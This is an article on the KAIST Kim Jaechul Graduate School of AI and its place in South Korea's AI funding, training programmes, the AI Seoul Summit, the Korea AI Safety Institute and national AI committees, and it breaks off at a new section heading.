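# The KAIST Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI in South Korean AI policy and AI safety governance

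## The graduate school, KAIST and the science ministry

The Kim Jaechul Graduate School of AI trains master's and doctoral students in artificial intelligence at KAIST, a state research university in Daejeon, South Korea. It opened in autumn 2019 as one of the first AI graduate schools to receive funding from the country's science ministry. South Korea has since hosted an international summit on AI safety, set up an institute to study AI risks and passed a general AI law. Accounts of the country's AI policymaking often mention KAIST, but the graduate school's own role is much less clear. KAIST has about 750 professors, according to its president in Money Today's *All 750 KAIST professors to become adjunct faculty of the 'AI College'* (2026), and several other parts of the university also work on AI, some of them on AI policy. English-language reports often refer to any of them simply as "KAIST".

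The government founded KAIST in 1971 as the country's first public university for research in science and engineering. KAIST's own board of directors approves new colleges, but the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) oversees the university, and the two work closely on AI. For example, the board approved the new College of AI on 11 December 2025, but AI colleges at the state science institutes were already on the government's national agenda, as Asia Business Daily's *KAIST to Establish AI College with 300 Students* reported. The government wants similar colleges at three more institutes, in Gwangju, Daegu and Ulsan, by 2027, and expects KAIST to write the standard curricula that the others will adopt.

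MSIT also funds AI graduate schools and administers the AI law. Because KAIST is the ministry's own university, a grant to the graduate school or a meeting invitation to one of its professors does not by itself show that anyone at the school influenced the ministry's decisions.

A separate agency, the Institute of Information and Communications Technology Planning and Evaluation (IITP), manages MSIT's research and training grants. In October 2024, MSIT and IITP opened a research consortium of four universities in Seoul's Yangjae district. It is the "hub" in Asia Business Daily's *Opening of Yangjae 'National AI Research Hub'* and is also called the National AI Research Lab in English. Kim Kee-eung, one of the graduate school's first professors, directs the lab and signed a November 2026 newspaper column as its director, *[AI인재강국] 연구가 깊어지는 곳에 인재가 모인다* (roughly, "Talent gathers where research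 deepens").

It is easy to credit such grants to the wrong part of KAIST. In 2026 KAIST announced that it had won an MSIT and IITP programme to train AI entrepreneurs, which runs from July 2026 to December 2031. The headline named only KAIST as the winner, but the winning team was Chang D. Yoo's in the School of Electrical Engineering.

The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a state-funded research laboratory separate from KAIST. It houses the Korea AI Safety Institute.

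### How the school began and what its professors work on

On 4 March 2019 MSIT chose KAIST, Korea University and Sungkyunkwan University from twelve applicants to its new AI graduate school programme, a scheme that pays universities to run master's and doctoral courses in AI. Song Chong, the chair professor behind KAIST's plan, already had something larger in mind. According to KAIST's *Success in Attracting a 2019 AI Graduate School*, a notice from the School of Electrical Engineering, he meant to develop the graduate school into an AI college and to have 30 full-time professors by 2023. (Chong is the family name, and the notice puts it first, as "Chong Song".)

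The school opened that autumn with Chong as its head. KAIST's *Facts and Figures*, an early page on Chong's website, lists thirteen core professors with an average age of 38. They had come from places such as Google Brain, IBM and Microsoft Research. The page gives a slightly lower hiring target of at least 25 full-time professors by 2023.

On 16 December 2020 Kim Jae-chul, the founder and honorary chairman of the Korean business group Dongwon, pledged a gift to KAIST over ten years, and KAIST agreed to rename the school after him. The school then had 13 full-time professors and 8 adjuncts, and KAIST set a new goal of 40 professors by 2030, according to Hwang's *Chairman Kim Jae-cheol's 'AI Voyage'.. 50 Billion Won Donation to KAIST*. English sources spell the donor's given name Jaechul, Jae-chul, Jaecheol or Jae-cheol.

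No current total for the school's professors has been found. The closest available figure comes from KAIST's *김재철AI대학원* (the school's Korean name), a staff page for a single training programme, which lists eighteen of the school's professors. This is best read as a minimum, since the page would not include professors outside the programme. If the true figure is close to eighteen, the school missed both of its 2023 targets by a wide margin.

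The same page describes the professors' research. Choi Jaesik, who leads the school's group in the programme, works on explainable AI, which means methods that show which inputs or internal features led a model to its output. James Thorne works on language processing and checking factual claims, and Edward Choi works on machine learning for healthcare. Others work on computer vision, robots that learn by trial and error, Bayesian models (which attach probabilities to their conclusions) and the mathematical theory of why deep learning works. At a KAIST technology briefing described in KAIST's *AI EXPO KOREA 2026*, Shin Jinwoo of the graduate school spoke on a general-purpose model for controlling robots, and his colleague Seong Joon Oh spoke on bringing general AI into private settings. The briefing also included trustworthy AI and interpretability, but it covered KAIST's AI research broadly,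 and not all the topics belong to the school.

This is mostly technical research, and the plans for the school's next building also suggest a technical focus. In February 2026 KAIST broke ground in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, for a research building that Kim's donations are paying for. It should be ready in February 2028. According to Asia Business Daily's *Honorary Chairman Kim Jaecheol Of Dongwon Group Invests 60.3 Billion Won*, it will have a 10-megawatt data centre and a robotics laboratory, with room for work on weather forecasting, drug development, healthcare and manufacturing. Asia Business Daily's *Seongnam City Breaks Ground on KAIST Kim Jaecheol Graduate School of AI* also mentions space for start-ups and public exhibitions. Neither report lists AI safety or AI policy among the building's uses, though people at the school may well work on them there.

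### Other parts of KAIST that work on AI

Four other units are easy to confuse with the graduate school when "KAIST" turns up in a policy document.

- The School of Computing is KAIST's computer science department. Its history goes back to 1971, and KAIST counts 5,410 graduates from it, with research in systems, security, graphics and human-computer interaction as well as AI.
- The KAIST AI Institute is a research hub. Its purpose, as KAIST describes it, is to bring together AI research now scattered over Daejeon and two sites in Seoul, Hongneung and Yangjae.
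- The Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy, in the College of Liberal Arts and Convergence Science, studies how governments fund and regulate science and technology.
- The Department of AI Futures, one of the four departments of the College of AI, covers AI ethics, policy, economics and the rules that should govern algorithms. Its stated aim is to train the experts who will shape national AI strategy.

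The last two are the obvious places for policy specialists to work at KAIST, and neither is part of the graduate school. The board approved AI Futures, along with the rest of the college, in December 2025, so AI Futures cannot have been involved in anything that happened in 2024.

In May 2017, two years before the graduate school was founded, KAIST set up an institute with a similar name to the AI Institute, the "KI for Artificial Intelligence". It was one of a series of research institutes that cut across departments, and its contact person was an electrical engineer. According to KAIST, 66 professors from 18 departments and schools said they wanted to join, and 22 had completed joint appointments by that September. KAIST does not explain whether the AI Institute grew out of the earlier one.

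KAIST expected the AI Institute to have a building in Pangyo by the end of 2027, close in time and place to the graduate school's building. The two buildings may be the same project or neighbours, but the announcements do not connect them. The Korea AI Safety Institute is also in Pangyo, near the school's future premises, but this does not show whether it works with the school.

### The College of AI

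The College of AI took its first undergraduates in spring 2026, and its graduate programme was due to start that autumn. It has four departments. AI Computing trains people to design AI agents, generative models, and models that combine text with images or sound. AI Systems covers chips and related hardware. The Department of AX (for "AI transformation") applies AI to fields such as manufacturing and biology, and AI Futures covers ethics and policy. KAIST's June 2026 slides, *Architecting a New Paradigm for Future AI Infrastructure*, group AI Computing and AI Systems into a "School of AI" and label AI Futures "FX".

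Its dean is Yoon Kuk-jin. Park (2026), in *[인사] KAIST*, reproduces a personnel list of 27 July 2026 that names Yoon as both dean and director of the KAIST AI Institute, so one person now runs two of the units most easily mistaken for the graduate school. He became dean before July, since DigitalToday had already called him dean on 1 June. He had been deputy director of the AI Institute since early 2025. He is not among the thirteen professors on Chong's early list.

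The college's advisers include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal) and Cho Kyung-hyun (New York University), along with people from Samsung Electronics, Naver Cloud and other Korean companies. Herald Business reported the appointments from a ceremony where the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave the keynote address. Responsible AI was one of the day's themes.

Most of the college's teachers have their main posts elsewhere in KAIST. DigitalToday reported in June 2026 that the college had 21 full-time professors and planned to have 218 adjuncts. In August KAIST's president put the numbers at 20 and 200.

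KAIST's own pages do not make clear how the graduate school now relates to the College of AI. In June 2026 KAIST still listed the graduate school under the College of Engineering. KAIST's *Academics*, an overview of the university from the same month, lists the College of AI as one of six colleges but does not mention the graduate school. The college's chart in the June slides also omits the graduate school, which has granted KAIST's AI degrees since 2019. This is odd because the slides describe part of the college's mission as building a system that "consolidates all of KAIST's AI capabilities".

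The omission matters more because the college also teaches graduate students. In an earlier version of the slides, prepared for applicants in March, KAIST (2026) said that the Department of AI Systems was recruiting its own master's and doctoral students for the autumn. AI Computing's subjects also overlap heavily with the work of the graduate school's professors.

The Department of AI Systems lists seven core professors and 33 affiliated ones, none of whom is on Chong's list of thirteen. KAIST's *Course Description* lists five teachers for the introductory course in AI Computing, and none of them is on Chong's list either. That list is several years old, so this is weak evidence by itself of where the college's teachers came from. But it fits the June slides, in which KAIST describes the AI Systems curriculum as a reworking of courses from electrical engineering and computer science. KAIST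 seems to have built the college largely alongside the graduate school, drawing on older departments. It has not explained whether this is the AI college that Chong wanted to grow out of the graduate school in 2019, or a replacement for that idea.

The boundary may soon get harder to see. Bae Chung-sik, a mechanical engineer (not to be confused with the science minister), became KAIST's president on 10 August 2026, as Money Today's *'Bae Chung-sik Era' at KAIST, AI Daejeon Announced* (2026) reported. Two weeks later he announced that all 750 KAIST professors would become adjunct faculty of the College of AI. If that happens, every professor in the graduate school will also hold a title in the college, as will professors in other fields, such as chemistry. A College of AI title will then be nearly useless for working out who did what, and a person's main department at the time will be a better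 guide.

The college did not exist in 2024, so it does not complicate the account of that year's events. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the leaders of South Korea, Britain and eight other nations adopted a joint declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. The Korea AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) opened on 27 November as a follow-up to the summit, to study risks such as misuse and loss of control, The Korea Times (2024) reported. South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, on 26 December 2024, and it has been in force since 22 January 2026.

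## What budgets and student numbers show about its training role

The graduate school's clearest link to the government is funding for training. Twelve universities applied to MSIT's AI graduate school programme in January 2019, setting out what they would teach and how they would work with companies and foreign universities, Jun reported in The Korea Times. KAIST was one of the three winners.

Each winner gets 9 billion won (about $8 million in 2019) over five years. If it does well enough in a performance review, the funding can run for ten years and reach 19 billion won. These sums are for each university, although Jun's wording could suggest that the three universities had to share them. The payment schedule for a later winner, Yonsei University, confirms this. According to Koo, in *"Accelerating AI Talent Development" Yonsei University Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence Opens*,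 Yonsei gets 1 billion won in its first year and 2 billion in each later year, which adds up to 9 billion after five years and 19 billion after ten.

The 2020 round gives a better idea of what a university has to promise to be selected. Twelve universities applied again, and the ministry chose Yonsei, Hanyang University and the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST). Jo reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Selects 3 New AI Graduate Schools* that the winners offered places for more than 40 master's and doctoral students, specialised AI courses and a good deal of hiring. Yonsei, for instance, said it would increase its full-time AI professors from 8 to 18 by 2024. KAIST's 2019 bid had also promised more professors, along with plans for the future AI college and for turning Pangyo into Asia's largest "AI Valley".

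The grant is good evidence that the ministry wanted KAIST to train researchers, but weak evidence of any other role, because none of the reported promises, from KAIST or anyone else, involved advising the government or studying AI safety.

KAIST's first five years in the programme ended in 2024. It was still taking part in November 2026, so it presumably passed its review, though neither KAIST nor the ministry seems to have published the result.

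### From three schools to ten, and then to AX

The ministry had chosen five universities by the end of 2019. The 2020 round brought the total to eight, and by June 2021 there were ten. The programme is now in its eighth year and still has ten. ZDNet Korea's *AI대학원 성과, 취업률로 재단?…핵심 연구 역량 놓친다* (2026) (roughly, "Judging AI graduate schools by their employment rates? That misses core research ability") lists them as KAIST, Korea University, Sungkyunkwan, Yonsei, UNIST, Hanyang, POSTECH, Seoul National University, Chung-Ang University and the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology.

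Since then the growth has come from separate schemes for people who apply AI to other fields. Nine universities have had grants for "AI convergence" graduate schools since 2022. In February 2026 the ministry launched the AX graduate schools, for students who combine AI with knowledge of an industry such as manufacturing or energy. A university must bid together with companies and train at least 40 graduate students, according to *New AX Graduate Schools Established... 10 New Institutions Selected This Year* in Asia Economy (also known in English as Asia Business Daily). Students can replace the master's thesis with an applied project. The ministry planned to start with 10 AX schools and reach 22 by 2030, but chose 15 in the first year.

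The AX schools also get more money, up to 3 billion won a year each and 16.5 billion over six years, while an AI graduate school gets at most 2 billion a year. At the maximum, all fifteen AX schools would cost 247.5 billion won over six years, compared with 190 billion over ten years for ten AI graduate schools on the original terms. The programme that funds KAIST's graduate school is therefore no longer the ministry's largest of this kind, and KAIST is one of ten universities in it, with no sign of special terms.

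### The donor's money and the state's

Kim Jae-chul's gift of 50 billion won over ten years averages 5 billion won a year. The MSIT grant, also over ten years, averages at most 1.9 billion won a year. On these two figures alone, the donor gives the school more than two and a half times as much as the ministry.

This comparison leaves out most of the state's money. KAIST is a state university, and its ordinary budget presumably covers much of the school's spending, including professors' salaries. The school's professors also win research grants from MSIT and IITP that are separate from the training grant, such as the one for the National AI Research Lab, whose researchers expect to use computer chips that the government bought in bulk in 2025. Kim's donations are also paying for the new building in Pangyo, so not all of that 5 billion a year goes to teaching or research. No budget for the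 whole school appears to be public, so the state's share of its funding can't be calculated, but it must be much higher than it looks from the two headline sums.

### Professors and students

Song Chong gave two hiring targets for 2023, one of 30 full-time professors and one of at least 25, while Jun reported that KAIST had promised to go from 10 to 20. Jun's figure is probably the fairest one to hold KAIST to, because it appears in an account of what the universities had offered the ministry. KAIST's *사람들* ("People") page lists eighteen professors, which is far short of 30 or 25 but close to 20. The page may leave some out, so the school could have met the lowest target.

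The later goal of 40 professors by 2030 is also ambiguous, because it may include adjuncts. Hwang described it as doubling the faculty, which is right only if the starting point was 21, the school's 13 full-time professors plus its 8 adjuncts. Starting from 13, the faculty would have had to triple. If the goal covers only full-time professors and the current number is near 18, the school needs to add about 22 in four years.

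The school had 138 students in December 2020, or nearly 11 for each full-time professor. No later total was found. KAIST's *Quick Facts* gives only the number of foreign students, which was 37 in January 2026 (22 master's and 15 doctoral students). That was under 4% of the foreign students in the College of Engineering.

Asia Business Daily reported that the new College of AI has 300 places: 100 for undergraduates, 150 for master's students and 50 for doctoral students. The 200 graduate places exceed the graduate school's total enrolment in 2020. KAIST has not said whether any of those places are for the graduate school's students. If none are, the college could soon train more AI graduate students than the school.

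### Where the graduates go

Across the whole programme, the AI graduate schools produced 660 graduates in 2025, and 220 of them had no job, according to ministry data that the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon obtained in September 2026. Lee wants the government to do more to help graduates find work and to track them afterwards.

An unemployment rate of one in three at graduation is about normal for South Korea at the moment, though it sounds bad for a scheme meant to fix a shortage. Among people who earned a doctorate in any subject in 2025, one in three was also unemployed at graduation, according to Herald Economy's *Record number of doctorates awarded even as PhD-level jobs fall short*. The comparison is rough because the AI schools' graduates include people with master's degrees. A count taken at graduation also misses jobs found later, and some graduates wait for a research post they want.

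Lee Ji-hyung, a Sungkyunkwan professor who heads the association of AI graduate schools, told ZDNet Korea that employment matters but should not be the only measure. In his view, the schools exist to produce researchers, so papers and new technology should count as well. He has an interest in a more lenient test, but his argument is reasonable. A government-funded institute that evaluates research policy similarly recommends checking whether graduates went into research and whether their jobs match what they studied.

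None of this can be done for KAIST, because there seems to be no public count of the graduate school's graduates and no record of how many found work, stayed in research or left the country. The 660 average out to 66 per school, but there is no reason to think they are evenly split. KAIST does publish this sort of information for its College of Business, whose *MS/Ph.D* page reports that 51% of graduates from 2022 to 2025 went into jobs and 46% into further academic work, and breaks the jobs down by industry. The AI school may well have trained many of the country's best AI researchers, but nobody outside KAIST can measure that until the school publishes a similar table.

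KAIST's awards are little evidence of what became of the graduate school's students. In December 2024 KAIST received a presidential citation at a science ministry event, partly for training software developers. Asia Economy mentioned the graduate school's degree programmes and its machine-learning bootcamp for start-ups, but much of the credit went to KAIST courses outside the school, such as one that trains people from other subjects as programmers. Seo Min-jun, a professor at the graduate school, won a separate citation from the prime minister and had published 28 papers at leading AI conferences in four years, a strong research record for one professor.

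The government's own target is also hard to check. In January 2020 MSIT said it would train 1,000 advanced AI and software specialists that year and about 10,000 a year by 2030. It expected AI graduate schools to train about 500 people in 2020, according to Lee, in *[Ministry of Science and ICT Report] Training 1,000 AI Professionals*. The 660 graduates of 2025 are less than 7% of the 2030 goal. Even 22 AX schools with 40 students each and the 300 places at the College of AI would add fewer than 1,200 people a year. Schools like KAIST's can therefore account for only a small part of the target, but the ministry never expected graduate schools to supply all 10,000, because it was also counting people from its "Innovation Academies".

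### The National AI Research Lab

The National AI Research Lab also trains graduate students, but through research. It brings together 45 professors' laboratories and about 200 graduate students from KAIST, Korea University, Yonsei and POSTECH. MSIT, IITP, the city of Seoul and the local district support it. Its director, Kim Kee-eung of the graduate school, has sat on a government AI committee.

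The lab is the school's most visible role in a national research project, but the school is only part of the consortium it leads. Kim does not say how many of the 45 laboratories belong to the graduate school, and some of KAIST's laboratories could be in the School of Computing or in electrical engineering. The 200 students belong to four universities, so their number cannot be used as the school's enrolment figure, which is missing.

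Kim's column describes three research themes:

- making models cheaper to train and run, with smaller models, new learning methods and better use of data
- general-purpose models for robots, which combine vision, language and other senses so that a robot can decide what to do in the physical world
- generative models for things like video and molecular structures, whose output has to obey the laws of physics or biology

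Safety is not one of them. Kim's account of the lab's work also leaves out misuse and loss of control, two of the risks that the Korea AISI studies.

Some of the research bears on safety in a broader sense. Kim wants the next stage to produce more trustworthy models and robots tested in real conditions. At the lab's showcase in October 2026, visitors from industry raised similar problems. A farm robot in a hot, damp greenhouse has to keep working when its sensors fail, and an AI system for dementia care has to run inside a hospital's closed network. Solving these reliability and privacy problems would make AI products safer to use, but it would not show a government whether a powerful model could help someone build a weapon, or whether people could keep control of it. Some of the 45 laboratories may work on such questions anyway, since a short newspaper column would hardly cover everything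 they do. But the three themes, as a description of what the ministry is funding, concern capability and cost.

Kim chose them because South Korea cannot match the largest AI powers in computing power or capital. The lab's professors therefore decided to look for a place in basic technology. For the same purpose, the lab has paired 19 senior academics from abroad with Korean researchers since it opened, and has signed agreements with institutes in Japan, Canada and France. Kim believes good people stay where the problems and colleagues are good.

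### The case for spending on talent, and who leaves

The ministry has made much the same case since 2019. That year it said other countries were spending heavily on AI education, citing a $1 billion college at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and China's plan for 50 AI colleges and research centres. In 2020 Choi Ki-young, then science minister, said that South Korea was well behind the United States in talent and should train a small elite first. At the College of AI's ceremony, the current minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, called AI talent "the most urgent priority" for investment, Herald Economy reported.

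The evidence for a shortage was stronger around 2020 than it is now. A late 2019 survey by a research institute of the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, found that employers were short of about 60% of the AI staff they needed. It also scored South Korea's AI talent at 5.2, with the United States at 10 and China at 8.1. Employers benefit when the state trains more people, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. Lee Ji-hyung says companies are now more interested in AI than before, but their hiring has not kept pace, partly because generative AI does some of the coding. If a third of graduates have no job when they finish, the problem can no longer be only a lack of trained people.

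The other worry is that South Korea pays to train researchers who then leave. Moves abroad by graduates of the state-funded AI courses have risen sharply, according to Edaily's *정부가 키운 AI 석·박사 3명 중 1명 미취업…해외 이동도 늘어* (2026; roughly, "One in three state-trained AI master's and PhD graduates is out of work, and more are moving abroad"). Yun and Jin of South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute also describe a net outflow of AI talent. A study covered in Asia Economy's *AI Talent Now Key to National Competitiveness* describes the same outflow and ranks the country only around 30th for its appeal to AI talent.

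Surveys of intentions give even more worrying figures. According to Asia Economy's *They Offer Twice the Salary, How Can They Refuse?*, a Bank of Korea analysis found that 42.9% of science and engineering staff were considering a job abroad within three years, as were 70% of those in their twenties and thirties. But considering a move takes less commitment than planning one. Yoon (2026), in *Nearly 1 in 5 Korean science Ph.D.s plan to leave Korea*, reported that 17.7% of new doctoral graduates in the natural sciences and 11.5% in engineering planned to leave. Neither survey was specifically about AI.

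The best evidence on where AI researchers work is more encouraging. In September 2026 the think tank Carnegie China published a study of 10,280 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference. Of those with a first degree from South Korea, 77.2% were working there. Only the United States kept a larger share, at 88.7%, while China kept 68.7%, according to Herald Economy's *'최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위'* (2026) (roughly, "Top AI talent chooses China more often than the US, with South Korea fourth").

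The two pictures are compatible. About 5.7% of the sample, or some 586 people, had taken their first degree in South Korea. If 77.2% of them stayed, about 134 left. The study found 487 researchers working in South Korea, so only about 35 had come from elsewhere, a net loss of roughly 100 people. (The same calculation for China closely matches the study's own counts of arrivals and departures.) South Korea keeps most of its AI researchers and loses more than it gains mainly because so few foreigners come. On this evidence, attracting people from abroad may be a bigger problem than stopping Koreans from leaving. However, the retention figure may be slightly too high. Many people who publish conference papers are still doctoral students, and if the study counts them as working where they study, some have yet to decide whether to leave.

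In the same study, KAIST rose from 15th in 2022 to third in the world, behind Peking University and Tsinghua University. The ranking is based on where the papers' authors were based, according to Herald Economy, though Carnegie China presents it as a ranking of institutions that produce top AI talent. It therefore measures KAIST's research more directly than its training. It also covers the whole university, so it includes conference papers by computer scientists, electrical engineers and others outside the graduate school.

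## Who took part in the Seoul summit, the AI Safety Institute and advisory bodies

Lists of members and guests are better evidence of a policy role than budgets, because they link a named person to a specific body and date. But they prove only that the person held a post or attended. Showing that a professor changed a decision would require something like meeting minutes or a draft with the professor's amendments, and none seem to be public for any of the bodies below. A missing name proves even less, because news reports tend to name only officials and a few well-known guests.

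### The AI Seoul Summit

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired a leaders' session by video link, where a few AI companies also described their safety measures. On the second day, MSIT and its British counterpart hosted an in-person meeting of digital ministers in Seoul. South Korea's foreign ministry ran the AI Global Forum at the same venue that day. The forum was technically a separate conference, but most of the participants were the same, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Someone who "took part in the Seoul summit" could therefore have attended any of three events, and a professor was much more likely to speak at the forum than to join the leaders' or ministers' sessions.

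Ten countries and the European Union also signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). In it they praised the creation of AI safety institutes and said they wanted to build an international network. The institutes might share information about what models can do, track accidents and build tests together. The statement does not oblige any country to set up an institute, but South Korea, Japan and Canada had all announced one by then. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda had diluted the summit, but considered the growing number of safety institutes an achievement.

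If anyone at the graduate school helped shape the summit, they most likely did so through an advisory group that MSIT formed three months before it. More than 20 experts from companies, universities and research institutes met a vice minister on 16 February 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Launch of Advisory Group Leading Global AI Norms... Preparing for Safety Summit*. They discussed how to evaluate AI safety, what companies should do and how to cope with AI's demand for electricity. The ministry planned to keep meeting them regularly, set the summit's goals and agenda with their help, and then consult Britain and the other participants. Asia Economy did not name the members, and there seems to be no public list, so it is unclear whether any of the school's professors were among them.

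The forum's speakers are only slightly better documented. Asia Economy's *Global AI Experts Unite* covers the first expert session, on digital rights, and names six speakers, from MSIT, the Polish government, Taejae University, a software industry association, Amazon Web Services and Naver Cloud. None was from KAIST, but the forum lasted all day, so people from KAIST could have spoken at other sessions. The venue was KIST, the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, which is separate from KAIST. There is no known record of anyone from the graduate school taking part in the summit, the forum or the advisory group.

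### Oh Hye-yeon's part in the Bengio report and the first presidential committee

KAIST has one documented link to the summit, through a report on the science of the most advanced AI. Governments at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, set up a panel of experts to write it. Yoshua Bengio led the work, and the interim report came out as the Seoul summit began. Asia Economy reported that two Korean professors took part, Lee Kyung-moo of Seoul National University and Oh Hye-yeon of KAIST, but did not explain what either of them did.

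Oh, whom some English sources call Alice Oh, belongs to the School of Computing, so that school should be credited with this link to the summit. Asia Economy's *Nation's Fate Hinges on AI... Committee as a Driving Force* (September 2024) describes Oh as a professor of computer science at KAIST.

The same is true of KAIST's most senior safety post that year. On 26 September 2024 President Yoon launched the National AI Committee to set national AI policy, with himself as chair, 30 members from outside government and ten ministers. Oh became chair of its subcommittee on safety and trust. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) lists the other four subcommittee chairs as professors at Yonsei and Seoul National University, the head of a law firm and a former chairman of another presidential committee.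 It names only the vice-chairman and the five subcommittee chairs, so someone from the graduate school could have been an ordinary member.

Bu's *4th Industrial Revolution Committee 3rd Term Launches* lists Oh among the AI experts who joined an earlier presidential committee in March 2020. This may help explain why the government turned to the same KAIST professor in 2024, although the graduate school had by then been open for five years.

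### What the Korea AI Safety Institute does

Korea AISI, which opened two months after the presidential committee, evaluates the risks of AI models and systems and looks for ways to reduce them. It also represents South Korea in work with safety institutes abroad and tries to help Korean AI companies expand overseas, according to its *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*. ETRI houses the institute and lists it as one of its own units. Korea AISI's *AISI Career* directs job applicants to ETRI's recruitment site.

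Its first director is Kim Myuhng-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University with three degrees from Seoul National University. Korea AISI's *AISI Leadership* credits Kim with "significant contributions to the legislation of the AI Basic Act in various capacities". The institute is describing its own director, but this is a more direct claim of helping to write the law than any in the records described here for the graduate school's professors.

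Kim said at the opening that the institute would support companies "rather than working as a regulatory body" (The Korea Times, *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches*, 2024). Kim remained director in November 2026 and told ZDNet Korea that the institute still can neither approve nor stop a release (*김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, 2026; roughly, "AI Safety Institute head Kim Myuhng-joo: AI's dangers are only beginning, and people who never used it will be victims too"). It provides evidence, and companies and the government decide what to do with it.

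In its first two years, the institute has tested models from the government's project to develop South Korea's own foundation models, and has taken part in assessments for the internet company Kakao and for parliament before they put AI systems to use. It has also studied the safety of AI agents with a research institute in Singapore. Kim told ZDNet Korea that the biggest gap is access to new models before their release, because developers do not have to give the institute access. Kim hopes to get it through diplomacy and new rules, and has asked the government for a sealed test facility that Korean companies could share.

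### KAIST's place in the consortium

The institute also opened with a consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies. KAIST joined as a university, and other members included Seoul National University, Korea University, Naver, KT and Kakao. The members signed a memorandum of understanding to cooperate on safety policy, evaluation and research. They planned to build and test safety frameworks and respond to international rules, according to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*.

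It is not clear who signed for KAIST. The only KAIST guest that Asia Economy named was Oh Hye-yeon, this time as director of the university's AI institute. Oh was probably KAIST's representative, but more than 40 people from industry, universities and research attended, so others from KAIST may have been there too. Director Kim said in Asia Economy's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* that each company and university also told the AI Safety Institute what it could contribute. KAIST's offer, which might have shown which departments would do the work, does not seem to be public.

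There is little public record of the consortium's work since then. In March 2026 Korea AISI published a Korean edition of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the full version of the report that Bengio led. The institute's experts translated it and added examples of South Korean law and technology from consortium members, according to Korea AISI's *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개* (2026) (roughly, "Korean version of the 2025 International AI Safety Report released"). The announcement does not identify which members supplied the examples. There may have been other, unannounced joint projects, but KAIST's membership alone is not evidence that the graduate school has worked with the institute.

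### Whether ETRI leaves the institute short of people

When Korea AISI opened, Asia Economy reported a concern that an institute attached to ETRI would have too few people for international work and thorough safety research. It had eight staff on loan from ETRI, with plans for 18 by January 2025 and about 30 eventually. Britain's institute, a year older, had about 130 staff and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year.

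ETRI had been more hopeful in June 2024, when its president, Bang Seung-chan, wanted to recruit a leading scholar as director and hinted at Ha Jung-woo of Naver Cloud. Looser rules for public research institutes had made such hiring easier, according to Asia Economy's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. Bang spoke before the criticism appeared, so his remarks are at most an early answer to it, and they do not address the difference in size.

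In 2026 Kim told ZDNet Korea that the institute cannot do every safety evaluation itself, because testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted. Kim wants specialist companies to take on particular fields and the institute to help them reach an international standard. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it does not settle whether ETRI's control makes good people harder to hire. The institute's current staff count does not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell whether it ever reached 30.

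### The National AI Strategy Committee

The graduate school has a much clearer place in the committee that replaced Yoon's. In September 2025 a decree by President Lee Jae-myung's government renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee and enlarged it from 45 members to 50. The committee also became responsible for coordinating AI policy between ministries and checking whether they carry it out, according to the law firm Shin & Kim.

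Shin Jinwoo, a professor at the graduate school, chairs the committee's subcommittee on technology innovation and infrastructure. Money Today's *Ha Jeong-woo* (2026) describes Shin only as a KAIST professor, but Shin's professor profile lists the graduate school as the department. Shin's remarks about a new foundation model for robots at the committee's first-anniversary meeting on 8 September 2026 also match Shin's topic at the KAIST technology briefing.

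Shin's post on computing power is the most senior government advisory role on record for a current member of the school's faculty. Shin's subcommittee proposed buying advanced chips for training large models and backed a better system for sharing the state's computing resources. It also secured incentives for building AI data centres outside the Seoul area in a law that takes effect in March 2027, according to Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026).

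It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened without the subcommittee. The committee mostly credits its subcommittees with having "supported" or "proposed" things, and other parts of the government also wanted more chips. Ha Jung-woo, who now runs the committee as its full-time vice-chairman, says it has real power because it can evaluate other bodies and review their budget plans. Ha has an obvious interest in saying so, but the decree did give the committee duties beyond offering advice. If Ha is right, a subcommittee chair has a better chance of affecting policy than an ordinary adviser, and Shin's post is the best evidence that the school has influence.

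Shin also stands to gain from the advice. At the anniversary meeting, Shin told Ha that researchers could go well beyond robot models if they had more chips. People who run AI laboratories will seldom advise a government to buy less, but it still makes sense to ask them because they know best what they lack.

Kim Kee-eung, also of the graduate school, was a member of the committee's talent subcommittee, according to the biography published with Kim's November 2026 column. The biography gives no dates and uses the past tense, so Kim had probably left by then. Jeonbuk National University's *Professor Yoon-Young Kim Appointed Member of National Top-Level AI Strategy Deliberation Body* (2025) lists the committee's original eight subcommittees, including a joint one for science and talent. The committee now has ten, with separate ones for science and for education and talent. It says only that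 the education and talent subcommittee supported programmes to train people in AI, which is too vague to connect with Kim. Like Shin, Kim had a stake in the subject as director of the National AI Research Lab, which relies on state funding.

None of the ten subcommittees has safety in its name, though Yoon's committee had a subcommittee for safety and trust. Safety work may continue elsewhere, such as in the subcommittee on global cooperation, which started a consultation body on AI governance in June 2026, or in one of the two special committees. Still, the KAIST professor who led the safety subcommittee in 2024 came from the School of Computing, and the graduate school's two known members have dealt with chips and training.

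Shin is also a member of the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology, according to the council's *Deliberative Members* list, which gives no starting date.

### Min Wonki, Kim Ju-ho and others

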